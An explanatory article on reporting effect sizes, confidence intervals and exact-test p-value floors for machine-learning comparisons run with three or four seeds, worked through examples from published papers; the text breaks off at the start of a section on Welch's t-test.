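# Reporting effect sizes and confidence intervals for machine-learning experiments with three or four seeds

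## Seeds, runs and what a comparison of two methods tries to show

Much machine-learning research compares a new method with an older one, called the baseline. Researchers train models with each method, score them on the same benchmark, and report the gap. Training involves chance, so the same method scores somewhat differently each time, and part of any gap is luck. Researchers repeat the training, commonly three to five times, and use statistics to judge whether the gap would persist with more repetitions. With so few repetitions, the usual statistical tools give odd results, and some cannot detect a difference, however large the gap.

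A *run* is one complete training of a model followed by its evaluation, which yields one score. A *seed* is the number that initializes a run's random number generators. "Three seeds" means three runs that differ only by chance.

### What a seed changes

Computers produce random-looking numbers with a fixed formula that starts from the seed. A training program uses these numbers to set the initial weights, the starting values of the quantities that training will adjust, and to shuffle the training examples. Many programs also use them to switch off parts of the network at random or to distort training images. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, they help decide which actions the model tries. Different initial weights and a different order of examples lead to a different final model, which gets different test questions right.

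*GzDRL* (2026), which describes a system for training simulated robots, isolates the effect of the seed. Five runs of a hovering task with the same seed produced identical models, each scoring 18.43. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a run's score from the average) of 1.27.

Repeating a run exactly is hard on ordinary graphics processors. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that a seed fixes the random numbers a program uses but does not guarantee the same result. It recommends planning for variation between runs.

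### How far the scores spread

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned large language models to reason in Greek. Accuracy did not improve, so they spent several weeks building five more training corpora. They then retrained one configuration with three seeds, changing only the initial adapter weights and the data order, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That range of 7.7 points was larger than every difference between recipes and datasets they had been trying to explain. Three runs are too few to tell whether the low score is ordinary variation between seeds or an occasional training failure.

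Many published gains are smaller than 7.7 points. *DyJR* (2026) reports an average of 34.1 for a new reinforcement-learning method, against 32.6 and 31.8 for two rivals, with three runs each. These are gains of 1.5 and 2.3 points. The paper does not present this as a significance test, because three runs give only a limited estimate of the variability. For comparison, *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which AI agents try to improve a small language model, reports standard deviations over three seeds that are mostly between one and three points but reach 6.9. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ, but it suggests that chance can easily produce gains of this size on some benchmarks.

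In 2018 Henderson, Islam and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly in a t-test (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the paper reports only one, so the experiment shows that such a difference can occur but not how often. They also noted that recent papers had averaged over fewer than five runs, or had picked the best few runs out of several.

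In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source of variation at a time on five tasks, 200 times each. Redrawing the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the data order or the choice of tuning settings. The total variation was about as large as the individual improvements that papers on those tasks had reported.

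Newer measurements mainly show that the spread varies widely from task to task. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, analysed 25 copies of the language model BERT, each pretrained from its own seed and fine-tuned with the same recipe. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.2 points on one language task, 0.5 on a second and 6.1 on a third. They also analysed 1,000 runs of a small image classifier, which had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The distribution was lopsided, with the worst run 8 points below the median, and a handful of runs will usually miss such a tail.

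Sometimes the noise is small enough not to matter. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests a warm-up stage before the main training of a 3-billion-parameter model. Over three seeds, the baseline's average benchmark scores were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the warm-up stage added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. These gains are large enough compared with the variation between seeds that a few runs are convincing. On a grammar benchmark, however, the effects for the same three seeds ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. A noise estimate from another paper, or even from another benchmark in the same paper, is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the noise directly.

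### Why so few runs

Experiments use few seeds because each run is a full training. For large language models, *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes repeated training with new seeds as too expensive to do at all. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that reliably detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per method, and that detecting one of 3.2 points would take about 40. Both numbers were beyond their budget.

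Thorough repetition takes even more computing, because it includes redoing the tuning of settings such as the learning rate, which also depends partly on chance. Bouthillier and colleagues needed 1,070 hours of computing for 100 repetitions when they redid the tuning every time, but 21 hours when they tuned once and reused the settings. Most published seeds reuse the settings, so they leave out the variation from tuning.

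Each additional run also helps less than the one before. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured this with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. On average, the uncertainty around a method's mean score was about 90% of that score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, while each added seed took as much compute as the first. The paper describes the benefit of using more than five seeds as small on most tasks, though it reports its own main results with ten.

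### New training runs and new test items

A benchmark score can change for two reasons. Training again produces a different model, and a new sample of test questions may suit the same model better or worse. An error bar for one source of variation doesn't measure the other.

In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (November 2026), Pant, Newpane and colleagues measured both the variation across seeds and the variation due to the choice of test items. They fine-tuned three small language models to answer in Nepali written in Latin letters, training each model with three seeds. They scored each run on 1,000 test items, chiefly with chrF++, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a text overlaps with a reference answer. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.62 to 0.97 points. To measure the effect of the test items, they drew 1,000 items at random from the test set, with repeats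 allowed, 2,000 times for each run. This gave 95% intervals that were 1.7 to 2.0 points wide.

Pant and colleagues describe the two kinds of variation as equal in size, but the figures are on different scales. A 95% interval is about four standard deviations wide, so the test items contribute a standard deviation of roughly 0.43 to 0.51, somewhat less than training noise does. In *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), a study of Latin texts, the standard deviations over three seeds (0.013 to 0.029) are similar to the half-widths of the test-item intervals (0.01 to 0.03), but a half-width is about two standard deviations, so these figures need converting too.

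The choice between the two intervals can determine the conclusion. Pant and colleagues computed both for each pair of models, including pairs with Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model they added for comparison. Bits per byte, in the last row, is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the reference answers, so lower is better.

| Comparison | Measure | Difference | 95% interval: new test items, same runs | 95% interval: new runs, same test items |
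|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B minus Qwen2.5-3B | chrF++ | −1.59 | −2.01 to −1.14 | −3.58 to 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B minus Llama-3.2-3B | chrF++ | 0.68 | 0.26 to 1.10 | −0.98 to 2.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B minus Qwen2.5-3B | chrF++ | −0.09 | −0.50 to 0.31 | −2.12 to 1.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B minus Llama-3.2-3B | bits per byte | −0.0530 | −0.0559 to −0.0501 | −0.0571 to −0.0490 |

In the first two rows, the test-item interval excludes zero and the training-run interval does not. These particular trained models differ on questions of this kind, but the next three trainings might not come out in the same order, and a claim about a *method* is usually a claim about new trainings too. The training-run intervals for chrF++ are four to five times as wide as the test-item intervals, a bigger gap than the raw noise levels would suggest. One reason is that both models answer the same items, so much of the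 luck in the items cancels. Another is that three runs give a poor estimate of the noise between runs, and the interval has to widen to allow for that. In the last row, bits per byte hardly varies between seeds, so three runs are enough to compare the methods.

Knopov and Shvai put the distinction into a formula. If every run gets its own fresh test sample, the variance (the squared standard deviation) of one score is

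Var(score) = σ² + v,

where σ² comes from retraining and v from the choice of test items. A larger test set shrinks v and leaves σ² untouched, so past some point only more runs help. In practice all runs usually face the same test set. Then the spread between runs says nothing about how far one method happens to suit those particular items, and extra runs do not average that advantage away.

Mistaking one kind of evidence for the other has led to confident but contradictory conclusions. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same training objective gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each effect was statistically significant against its run's own controls, but the second had the opposite sign from the other two.

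Language models add another source of variation, because a trained model often picks its words at random and can answer the same question differently on a second try. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) treats this as a component of noise separate from the choice of questions. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points from evaluation seeds alone, with the largest on mathematics tests of only 30 or 40 questions. Evaluating one trained model twenty times gives a more precise score, but it still counts as one run and gives no information about retraining. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured evaluation and training variation separately for sparse autoencoders, tools that split a language model's internal activity into interpretable parts. Chanin first re-evaluated one fixed autoencoder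 five times, then trained four variants with three seeds each. On nine of the quality metrics, the best variant was different for each training seed.

### The statistical terms, on one comparison

The second row of the table illustrates most of the definitions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 30.79, 30.78 and 32.00 in its three runs, an average of 31.19. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 30.51.

The *standard deviation* measures how much single runs vary, and is 0.70 points for the larger model. The *standard error* measures how uncertain the average is, and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. For three runs, this is 0.70/√3, or about 0.40 points. With twelve runs, the standard deviation would stay near 0.70 while the standard error would fall to about 0.20. Papers print either one after a "±" sign. Pant and colleagues print standard deviations, while Henderson and colleagues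 print standard errors. A reader who confuses the two measures will misjudge the noise by a factor of √3 at three runs.

An *effect size* measures how large the difference is. The simplest is the *raw difference*, the average gain in the metric's own units, here 0.68 points. Dividing it by the pooled standard deviation of the runs, 0.73, gives a standardised effect size, known as Cohen's d, of 0.93.

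The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that the true difference between the methods is 0 and the observed 0.68 is due to chance. The *p-value* is the probability, if that assumption holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Welch's t-test, a common test for comparing two averages, gives a p-value of about 0.32 for these six scores, so roughly one experiment in three would give a result at least this extreme if the methods did not differ. The *significance threshold* is the p-value below which researchers reject the null hypothesis, by convention 0.05. Since 0.32 is above 0.05, the result is "not significant", but this does not show that the methods are equal.

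A *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments, usually 95%. Here the interval runs from −0.98 to 2.33, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of almost one point to a gain of more than two.

The calculations so far treat the two sets of runs as unrelated, which is an *unpaired* comparison. A *paired* comparison matches each run of the new method with a baseline run that has the same seed and data split, and analyses only the *paired differences*. In the pre-pretraining study above, the three differences are 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7. Their average has a standard error of about 0.07, compared with about 0.18 if the matching is ignored. Pairing helps to the extent that the shared seed and data split shift both scores in the same direction.

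### What a comparison should tell the reader

A reader who wants to use a method needs to know how much better it is, how sure the researchers are, and which runs and datasets the result holds for. A p-value alone only partly shows how sure the researchers are, and it doesn't show how much better the method is.

The third is the easiest to neglect. It depends on the *unit of replication*, which is what the researchers independently repeated. Three runs on the same 1,000 test items provide three observations about training and 1,000 about the items, not 3,000 about the method. Any number of runs on one benchmark provides only one observation about benchmarks.

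Readers may not realize that researchers had to decide which runs to include. Pant and colleagues trained one of their models a second time with seed 42, partly to keep software versions consistent, but its validation loss jumped from 1.46 to 6.99 within 100 steps. They excluded this run under a rule that they disclose having written after seeing its test scores. With three runs per model, excluding one can change the average, the spread and the conclusion.

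## Which p-values exact tests can return with three or four seeds

An *exact test* considers every rearrangement of the data that is possible under the null hypothesis, and its p-value is the share of them that are at least as extreme as the observed result. Three seeds allow few rearrangements, so the p-value can take only a few values. With three pairs of runs, the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25, so the test can't reach significance at a threshold of 0.05, whatever the results.

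### Three paired differences

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) fine-tuned a small language model in a pilot experiment with three seeds. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer. They trained one version on prompts that several automatic judges disagreed on most, and the other on a random sample of the same size. A separate judge scored both versions on 120 new prompts. The disagreement version scored higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 with the three seeds, a mean of 0.023.

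If the choice of prompts made no difference, each seed's two scores could just as easily have been swapped between the versions, which would flip the sign of that seed's difference. Three differences therefore have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely sign patterns. The *sign-flip test* adds up the differences under each pattern and counts the sums at least as far from zero as the observed one.

| Signs given to 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 | Distance of the sum from zero | Patterns at least this far from zero | Two-sided p |
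|---|---|---|---|
| + + + or − − − | 0.070 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| + + − or − − + | 0.066 | 4 of 8 | 0.50 |
| + − + or − + − | 0.004 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
| − + + or + − − | 0.000 | 8 of 8 | 1.0 |

The pilot's result is in the top row, so its exact p-value is 0.25. It would still be 0.25 if every difference were a hundred times larger. An earlier report of the experiment gave 0.13, the one-sided value of 1/8 rounded to two decimals. A one-sided test counts only results in the direction the researchers predicted. Afrin and Shihab say the two-sided test has four attainable levels below 1, but it has only three, and the fourth level is 1 itself.

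*Multiple testing* (2026) credits the method to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who applied it to data Charles Darwin had collected. The paper works through six of Darwin's pairs by listing all 64 sign patterns.

Many papers use the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* instead. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring sign, so that the smallest gets rank 1, and then adds up the ranks of the positive ones. Holt and Sullivan (2023), in *Permutation tests for experimental data*, a survey for experimental economists, explain that this is just the sign-flip test applied to ranks. For three pairs the distinction disappears. As long as the three differences are nonzero and unequal in size, both tests return the same p-value, and it depends only on which difference has the odd sign:

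- no odd one out: 0.25
- the smallest: 0.50
- the middle one: 0.75
- the largest: 1.0

If the methods do not differ, each of these four values occurs in a quarter of experiments. The plain sign test, which counts only wins and losses, can return only two values with three seeds, 0.25 when one method wins on all three and 1.0 for any mixed result.

### Four pairs

Four pairs have 16 sign patterns, and at this size the two tests start to give different p-values. The signed-rank test adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately, and the smaller sum determines which of six p-values it returns.

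| Ranks on the weaker side (1 = smallest difference, 4 = largest) | Signed-rank p |
|---|---|
| none | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 |
| 3, or 1 and 2 | 0.625 |
| 4, or 1 and 3 | 0.875 |
| 1 and 4 against 2 and 3 | 1.0 |

With four seeds, a method that wins on three can get a signed-rank p-value from 0.25 to 0.875, depending on how large its one loss is relative to its wins. The sign-flip test uses the differences themselves instead of their ranks and can return any multiple of 0.125 up to 1. For differences of +4.0, −3.0, +2.0 and +1.5, the sign-flip test gives 0.50 and the signed-rank test gives 0.625.

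Holt and Sullivan prefer the sign-flip test when the sizes of the differences are meaningful, because ranking discards information. They reserve the signed-rank test for data with suspect outliers. In their example with six pairs, replacing one price of 329 with 700 raised the one-sided p-value to 0.41 in the sign-flip test but only to 0.22 in the signed-rank test. A training run that collapses is a similar outlier, but it is debatable whether to reduce its influence, since a method that sometimes collapses has a real defect. With three or four seeds, the choice of test barely matters because neither can return a p-value below 0.05.

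### What "exact" assumes

These p-values are exact only if each difference was equally likely to come out positive or negative at its observed size. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, states that the two scores in a pair must be interchangeable, or the differences must be independent and symmetric around zero. Equal averages are not enough. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (2026) makes the same point about the signed-rank test, which researchers often choose because they believe it assumes almost nothing.

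Suppose a new method gains one point in 90% of runs and loses nine points in the other 10%, so that its average gain is zero. It will win on all of three seeds in 73% of experiments, and on all of six seeds in 53%. Six wins out of six give p = 0.031, so more than half of the six-seed experiments would show a significant gain although the average gain is zero. The exact test correctly rejects the hypothesis that the two methods behave identically, but most readers would take the result to mean that the new method is better on average.

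### The smallest attainable p-value

The most extreme outcome with n pairs is that all n differences have the same sign. This can happen in two ways, all positive or all negative, out of 2ⁿ sign patterns that are equally likely under the null hypothesis, so the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/2ⁿ. The help page *Why can't the Wilcoxon matched pair test ever report a P value*, from the statistics software company GraphPad, compares this to the chance that n fair coins all land the same way.

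Unpaired tests have a different minimum p-value. They pool the scores and count the ways to assign the labels "new" and "baseline" to them. With three seeds per method, the six scores can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. If all three new scores beat all three baseline scores, only that split and its reverse are as extreme, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. This minimum is the same for the Mann–Whitney test, which uses ranks, and for a label-permutation test, which uses the scores themselves.

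| Runs per method | Sign patterns, paired | Smallest two-sided p, paired | Ways to split the labels, unpaired | Smallest two-sided p, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.25 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0625 | 252 | 0.0079 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 | 924 | 0.0022 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.016 | 3,432 | 0.00058 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.0078 | 12,870 | 0.00016 |

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given true size. It is zero when the smallest p-value the test can return is above the significance threshold. According to GraphPad, this is true of the signed-rank test with five or fewer pairs at the usual two-sided threshold of 0.05. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) gives the general condition that a paired test on n differences can reject at threshold α only if 2ⁿ⁻¹ is at least 1/α. For α = 0.05, 2ⁿ⁻¹ must be at least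 20, so n must be at least six.

With six pairs, only the smallest possible p-value is below 0.05, because the next one is 0.0625. A single loss, however small, is enough to miss the threshold. *Phase-HDC* (2026), which applies the test to six datasets rather than six seeds, notes that a result at the smallest p-value establishes at most that the direction of the difference never reverses. With seven pairs, a method can lose on one seed and still get below 0.05 if the loss is the smallest or second-smallest of the seven differences in magnitude.

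One-sided tests halve the smallest possible p-value, to 0.125 for three pairs, 0.0625 for four and 0.031 for five. Five seeds can therefore produce a significant one-sided result. The test is legitimate if the researchers committed to a direction before seeing the scores. If they choose the direction afterwards, they are running a two-sided test and reporting half its p-value.

### Why pairing raises the floor

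The paired test has a higher minimum p-value than the unpaired test, even though it uses more information about the experiment, because pairing allows fewer rearrangements of the scores. An unpaired test can swap one method's score from seed 1 with the other method's score from seed 3, but a paired test can swap it only with the other method's score from seed 1. With three seeds, this leaves 8 rearrangements instead of 20. Each additional pair halves the paired test's minimum, while each additional run per method cuts the unpaired test's minimum to between a quarter and a third of its previous value.

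The unpaired test's smallest possible p-value is also harder to reach. The paired test returns its smallest p-value when the new method wins within every pair. The unpaired test does so only when the worst new run beats the best baseline run, which may not happen even with a consistent gain if the seed or data split shifts both scores a lot. Holt and Sullivan give an example with six pairs, in which the same groups of people traded in markets with three sellers and with five. Prices were higher with three sellers in all but one group. The paired one-sided p-value is 0.031. Ignoring the pairing raises it to 0.27, because the groups differ so much from each other.

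With three seeds per method, dropping the pairing lowers the smallest possible p-value from 0.25 to 0.10. But if the paired runs share a data split or initial weights, their scores tend to move together. The 20 ways of dividing the six scores between the two methods are then not equally likely, so the 0.10 is no longer exact. The unpaired test is fine if the runs share nothing that affects the scores. Researchers have to choose between the tests before seeing the scores, and the lower p-value alone is not a reason to drop the pairing.

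The two groups can also differ in size. Holt and Sullivan analyse an experiment with three market sessions of one kind and four of another, in which all three prices in the first group exceed all four in the second. Seven sessions can be split into groups of three and four in 35 ways, so p = 2/35, or 0.057. With three runs against five, there are 56 splits, and the smallest p-value a rank test can return is 0.036. Adding two runs of the baseline, which often takes less compute, can therefore allow an unpaired rank test to return a p-value below 0.05 while the new method stays at three seeds.

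### Reported values below the floor

Papers sometimes report p-values that an exact test could not have produced. One cause is the *normal approximation*, a large-sample shortcut that uses a bell curve instead of listing the possible sign patterns. When all the differences have the same sign, the uncorrected approximation for the signed-rank test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.11 with three pairs, 0.068 with four and 0.043 with five. The smallest exact value with five pairs is 0.0625, so a paper that reports a two-sided signed-rank p-value of 0.043 from five seeds has almost certainly used the approximation. The exact test would not have found its result significant at the 0.05 level.

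Authors may not know which version they ran. *The Weight of Teamwork* (2026), a study of teams of language models searching for scientific laws, reports that its early analyses removed differences of exactly zero before calling SciPy, a widely used Python library, and later ones left them in. Both conventions ignore the zeros when ranking, but SciPy's automatic choice of method can depend on whether zeros are present, and the p-values differed. One changed from 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. None of the study's conclusions changed, since its p-values were either tiny or large. With five seeds, the same switch can turn a non-significant result into a significant one.

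Another cause is random sampling. When the full list of sign patterns is too long, programs draw patterns at random and estimate the p-value from those. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that this adds a floor of 1/(B + 1) for B draws, or about 0.0001 with 10,000 draws. More draws lower that floor but not the one set by the number of pairs. With three seeds, the smallest possible p-value is still about 0.25 even after a million draws. A printed value of 0.24 is usually 0.25 with sampling error, and since the full list has only eight patterns, there is no reason to sample from it.

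### How a p-value comes out near 1

An exact test returns its smallest p-value when one method wins on every seed. With three seeds, that two-sided p-value is 0.25 before any correction. If a method with a positive average is instead reported with p = 1.0, there are four possible explanations, and they mean quite different things.

**Mixed signs.** Differences of +6.0, −0.5 and −1.0 give p = 1.0, even though their average is +1.5, which many papers would present as a solid gain. The only positive difference is also the largest in size, so all eight sign patterns give a sum at least as far from zero as the observed one. Raising the +6.0 to +60 would not change the p-value, because a single run would still supply the whole gain.

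*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides real examples. The researchers trained the language model Qwen3-8B on solutions to mathematics problems, chosen in different ways. STaR keeps the model's own solutions if they reach the known answer. Majority voting keeps the solutions that agree with the model's most common answer, so it needs no known answers. For comparison, the researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on solutions from a much larger model. The last column shows the results of applying the sign-flip test to the reported changes in accuracy, each measured from the model before this training.

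| Source of the training solutions | Test problems | Change on three seeds, in points | Mean | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | AIME competition | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | +14.5 | 0.25 |
| Own solutions, known answers (STaR) | Medium-difficulty set | +5.6, +5.6, +6.9 | +6.0 | 0.25 |
| Own solutions, majority vote | AIME competition | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | +0.8 | 0.75 |
| Own solutions, majority vote | Medium-difficulty set | +4.0, −2.8, −1.0 | +0.1 | 1.0 |

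Gains of 14.5 points and 6.0 points get the same p-value as the pilot's gain of 0.023. The p-value of 1.0 in the last row does carry some information, because the effect is positive for some seeds and negative for others, and the average is close to zero. If the researchers had stopped after the first seed, they would have reported a gain of four points.

STaR beats majority voting on all three seeds, by 1.6, 8.4 and 7.9 points, so a paired test gives p = 0.25. Its worst run also beats the best majority-vote run, so an unpaired test gives p = 0.10, but neither p-value reflects how large the gap is.

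Xu and colleagues also counted the problems each method learned to solve and those it could no longer solve. Pooling those counts over two of the seeds gave a much smaller p-value, 0.0076, for the difference between the methods. They declined to rely on it because pooling treats individual problems as if they were separate training runs. That seems right, given that the third seed showed a difference in the opposite direction.

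Two paired runs can tie, giving a difference of exactly zero, especially on a small test set where accuracy moves in steps. Flipping the sign of a zero changes nothing, so the signed-rank test normally drops tied pairs, which raises the lowest p-value it can return. *Assembly Theory and the Smallest Grammar Problem* (2026) has ten pairs, and a single tie raises its lowest possible p-value from 0.0020 to 0.0039. This hardly matters with ten pairs, but the effect is severe with three. One tie and two wins give 0.50, and two ties and a win give 1.0. If all three pairs tie, no data remain to test, and some programs return an error. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), which uses a sign test to decide whether an AI agent's changes to itself are improvements, instead defines the p-value as 1 in that case so that the test does not reject.

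Three exact ties often mean that the new component was never switched on, or that both scores came from the same saved model.

A one-sided test for a gain gives a p-value near 1 when the method does clearly worse. With three losses out of three, all eight patterns have a sum at least as high as the observed one, so p = 1.0. In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) used 30 seeds to test whether changes in a model's explanations give early warning that its predictions are about to become unreliable. Under one type of change in the data, the warning came a median of 14 steps too late, and only 7% of runs gave any advance notice. The test for a positive lead returned a corrected p-value of 1.000, which reflects a large and consistent effect in the opposite direction rather than no effect. Szandala and Raczkowski record it as a failed prediction.

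The same thing happens by accident when someone passes the two lists of scores to the software in the wrong order. If the new method wins on every seed, the test then returns p = 1.0 instead of 0.125.

Researchers who run many tests will get some low p-values by luck, so they usually adjust for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by that number. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, then raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. Both methods cap corrected values at 1. Under either method, the lowest possible corrected value is the number of tests times the smallest p-value the exact test can return, or 1 if that product is greater than 1.

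Suppose a method beats the baseline on all three seeds on each of four datasets. Each dataset gives p = 0.25, and correcting for four tests raises each p-value to 4 × 0.25 = 1.0, even though the method won all twelve comparisons. Losing all twelve would give the same p-values. The correction is appropriate for four separate claims, one about each dataset. To make one claim about the method overall, researchers need a joint test over the datasets.

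Using five seeds does not fix the problem. *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (2026) uses five seeds and runs a family of seven tests. In two of the tests, all five differences had the same sign, which gives p = 0.0625, and the Holm correction raised both p-values to 0.4375. *GraphNetz* (2026), a toolkit for comparing neural networks that process graphs, calculates that its lowest corrected p-value with five seeds would be about 0.375. It still recommends the signed-rank test as the default for small samples. That advice works for the ten seeds in the toolkit's own comparison, where the smallest possible uncorrected p-value is 1/512, but not for three, where all six corrected p-values would be 1.0.

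Seven seeds can also be too few. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports using seven per configuration, a fixed budget not chosen for statistical power. The lowest possible p-value with seven seeds is 0.016, and a Holm correction over the eight tests in one of the paper's families would raise it to 0.125. Even when all the seeds' differences point the same way, significance at 0.05 after correction requires eight seeds per test for a family of four tests and nine for a family of eight.

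Correction can also produce p-values of 1 when the floor is irrelevant. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of how software agents manage their memory, compares conditions across 60 test scenarios, which allows 2⁶⁰ sign patterns. Of its six corrected p-values, four are 1.0 and two are 0.77. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest of six p-values by six, so the smallest uncorrected value must have been about 0.13. The evidence was weak before correction, but reporting only "p = 1.0" makes it look weaker, so papers should report the uncorrected values alongside the corrected ones.

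### A decision rule that three seeds cannot satisfy

The floor can also undermine statistical advice. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a procedure for judging small gains on a tight budget. Researchers train the baseline and the new variant with the same three seeds and take the paired differences. They may claim a significant improvement only if a bootstrap interval, computed by resampling the three differences, lies entirely above zero and the sign-flip test gives p < 0.05.

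Du tried the procedure on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10N (a version with noisy human labels), and on AG News, a set of news headlines. Two of the eight conditions compared the baseline with an identical copy of itself. The other six added standard training techniques that Du expected to improve accuracy by roughly 0.5 to 2 points.

| Dataset | Change to the baseline | Mean gain, in points | Bootstrap 95% interval | Sign-flip p | Unpaired t-test p |
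|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | label smoothing | 1.82 | 0.37 to 2.62 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | smoothing and stronger augmentation | 0.93 | 0.32 to 1.47 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10N | label smoothing | 1.02 | −1.26 to 2.25 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10N | smoothing and stronger augmentation | 0.93 | 0.35 to 1.41 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| AG News | none | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
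| AG News | label smoothing | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| AG News | smoothing and word dropout | 1.03 | 0.76 to 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.003 |

Every value in the sign-flip column is one of the four listed, except that some entries are 0.24 rather than 0.25 because Du sampled the sign patterns instead of listing them all. For five of the six real changes, the differences for all three seeds had the same sign. The p-value for CIFAR-10N is 0.50 because one seed's difference had the opposite sign from the other two and was the smallest in magnitude.

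With three seeds, the test cannot return a p-value below 0.25, so the procedure's second condition fails whatever the data. The bootstrap interval therefore cannot affect the decision, and a gain of 50 points would get the same answer as a gain of half a point. The procedure never declared an improvement, which Du presents as deliberate caution, saying that very small p-values are hard to obtain with three seeds. If the added techniques do help, as Du expected when choosing them, the procedure missed all six improvements.

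Du also suggests that with five or more seeds the procedure becomes less strict and can detect moderate effects with reasonable power. But with five seeds the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, so an exact version of the rule still cannot be satisfied. If the test instead uses 1,000 random draws, sampling error would push the p-value below 0.05 in roughly one in twenty-five analyses where the variant wins on all five seeds. The exact version needs at least six seeds, and with six the variant must win on all of them.

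The two no-change conditions were meant to show how often the procedure raises a false alarm. But both copies of the baseline ran with the same seeds, so their scores were identical and the differences were exactly zero. The unpaired t-test also gave 1.00 in these rows, so they cannot support Du's claim that the t-test flags changes more readily than the procedure does. To measure a false-positive rate, Du would have had to train the same baseline with two different sets of seeds, apply the procedure to the resulting differences, and repeat this many times. No training is needed to find the rate for the three-seed rule, which is zero because the rule never flags a change.

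## What a t-test adds and how large a difference it can detect

With three seeds, a t-test can return a p-value far below the exact test's minimum of 0.25 because it assumes that scores are normally distributed across runs. Three runs are too few to check this assumption, and even when it holds, the test reliably detects only very large differences.

### How the paired test gets below the floor

The paired t-test divides the average paired difference by its standard error:

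t = mean / (s / √n),

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and n is the number of pairs. If the differences are normal and their true average is zero, t follows a known distribution that depends only on the *degrees of freedom*, the number of independent pieces of information behind s. Three pairs have two degrees of freedom, and the two-sided p-value is then

p = 1 − |t| / √(t² + 2).

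Since t has no upper limit, p can get as close to zero as the data allow.

The STaR gains from the previous section were 5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 points. Their mean is 6.03 with a standard error of 0.43, so t is about 13.9 and p is about 0.005. The gains in the preference-optimisation pilot were 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, so t is about 2.18 and p is about 0.16. The exact test gave p = 0.25 for both. The t-test gives them different p-values because the STaR gains are nearly equal and the pilot's third gain is close to zero.

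Writing t out in terms of the three differences gives an equivalent formula:

p = 1 − |d₁ + d₂ + d₃| / √(3(d₁² + d₂² + d₃²)).

The three differences can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. The sign-flip test compares that point with the eight points produced by every combination of signs, including the original. If the differences are independent and normal with mean zero and equal spread, every direction from the origin is equally likely, so the t-test can compare the point with all points on the sphere that is centered at the origin and passes through it. The p-value is the share of the sphere that lies at least as close as the observed point to the line on which all three differences are equal.

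Three identical nonzero differences give p = 0. This can happen through rounding alone, for example when the test set is so small that accuracy can take only a few values, so such a p-value means little.

For p to fall below 0.05 with three pairs, t must exceed 4.30. This requires all three differences to have the same sign and the smallest to be more than half the average. One very large gain doesn't help, because it raises the standard error as fast as the average. The earlier example of +6.0, −0.5 and −1.0 gives p = 0.57 in a t-test, and replacing the 6.0 with 60 only lowers it to 0.44.

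### Unpaired runs

Two versions of the t-test compare unpaired runs. Student's version assumes that both methods vary equally between runs and pools the two standard deviations. Welch's version estimates them separately:

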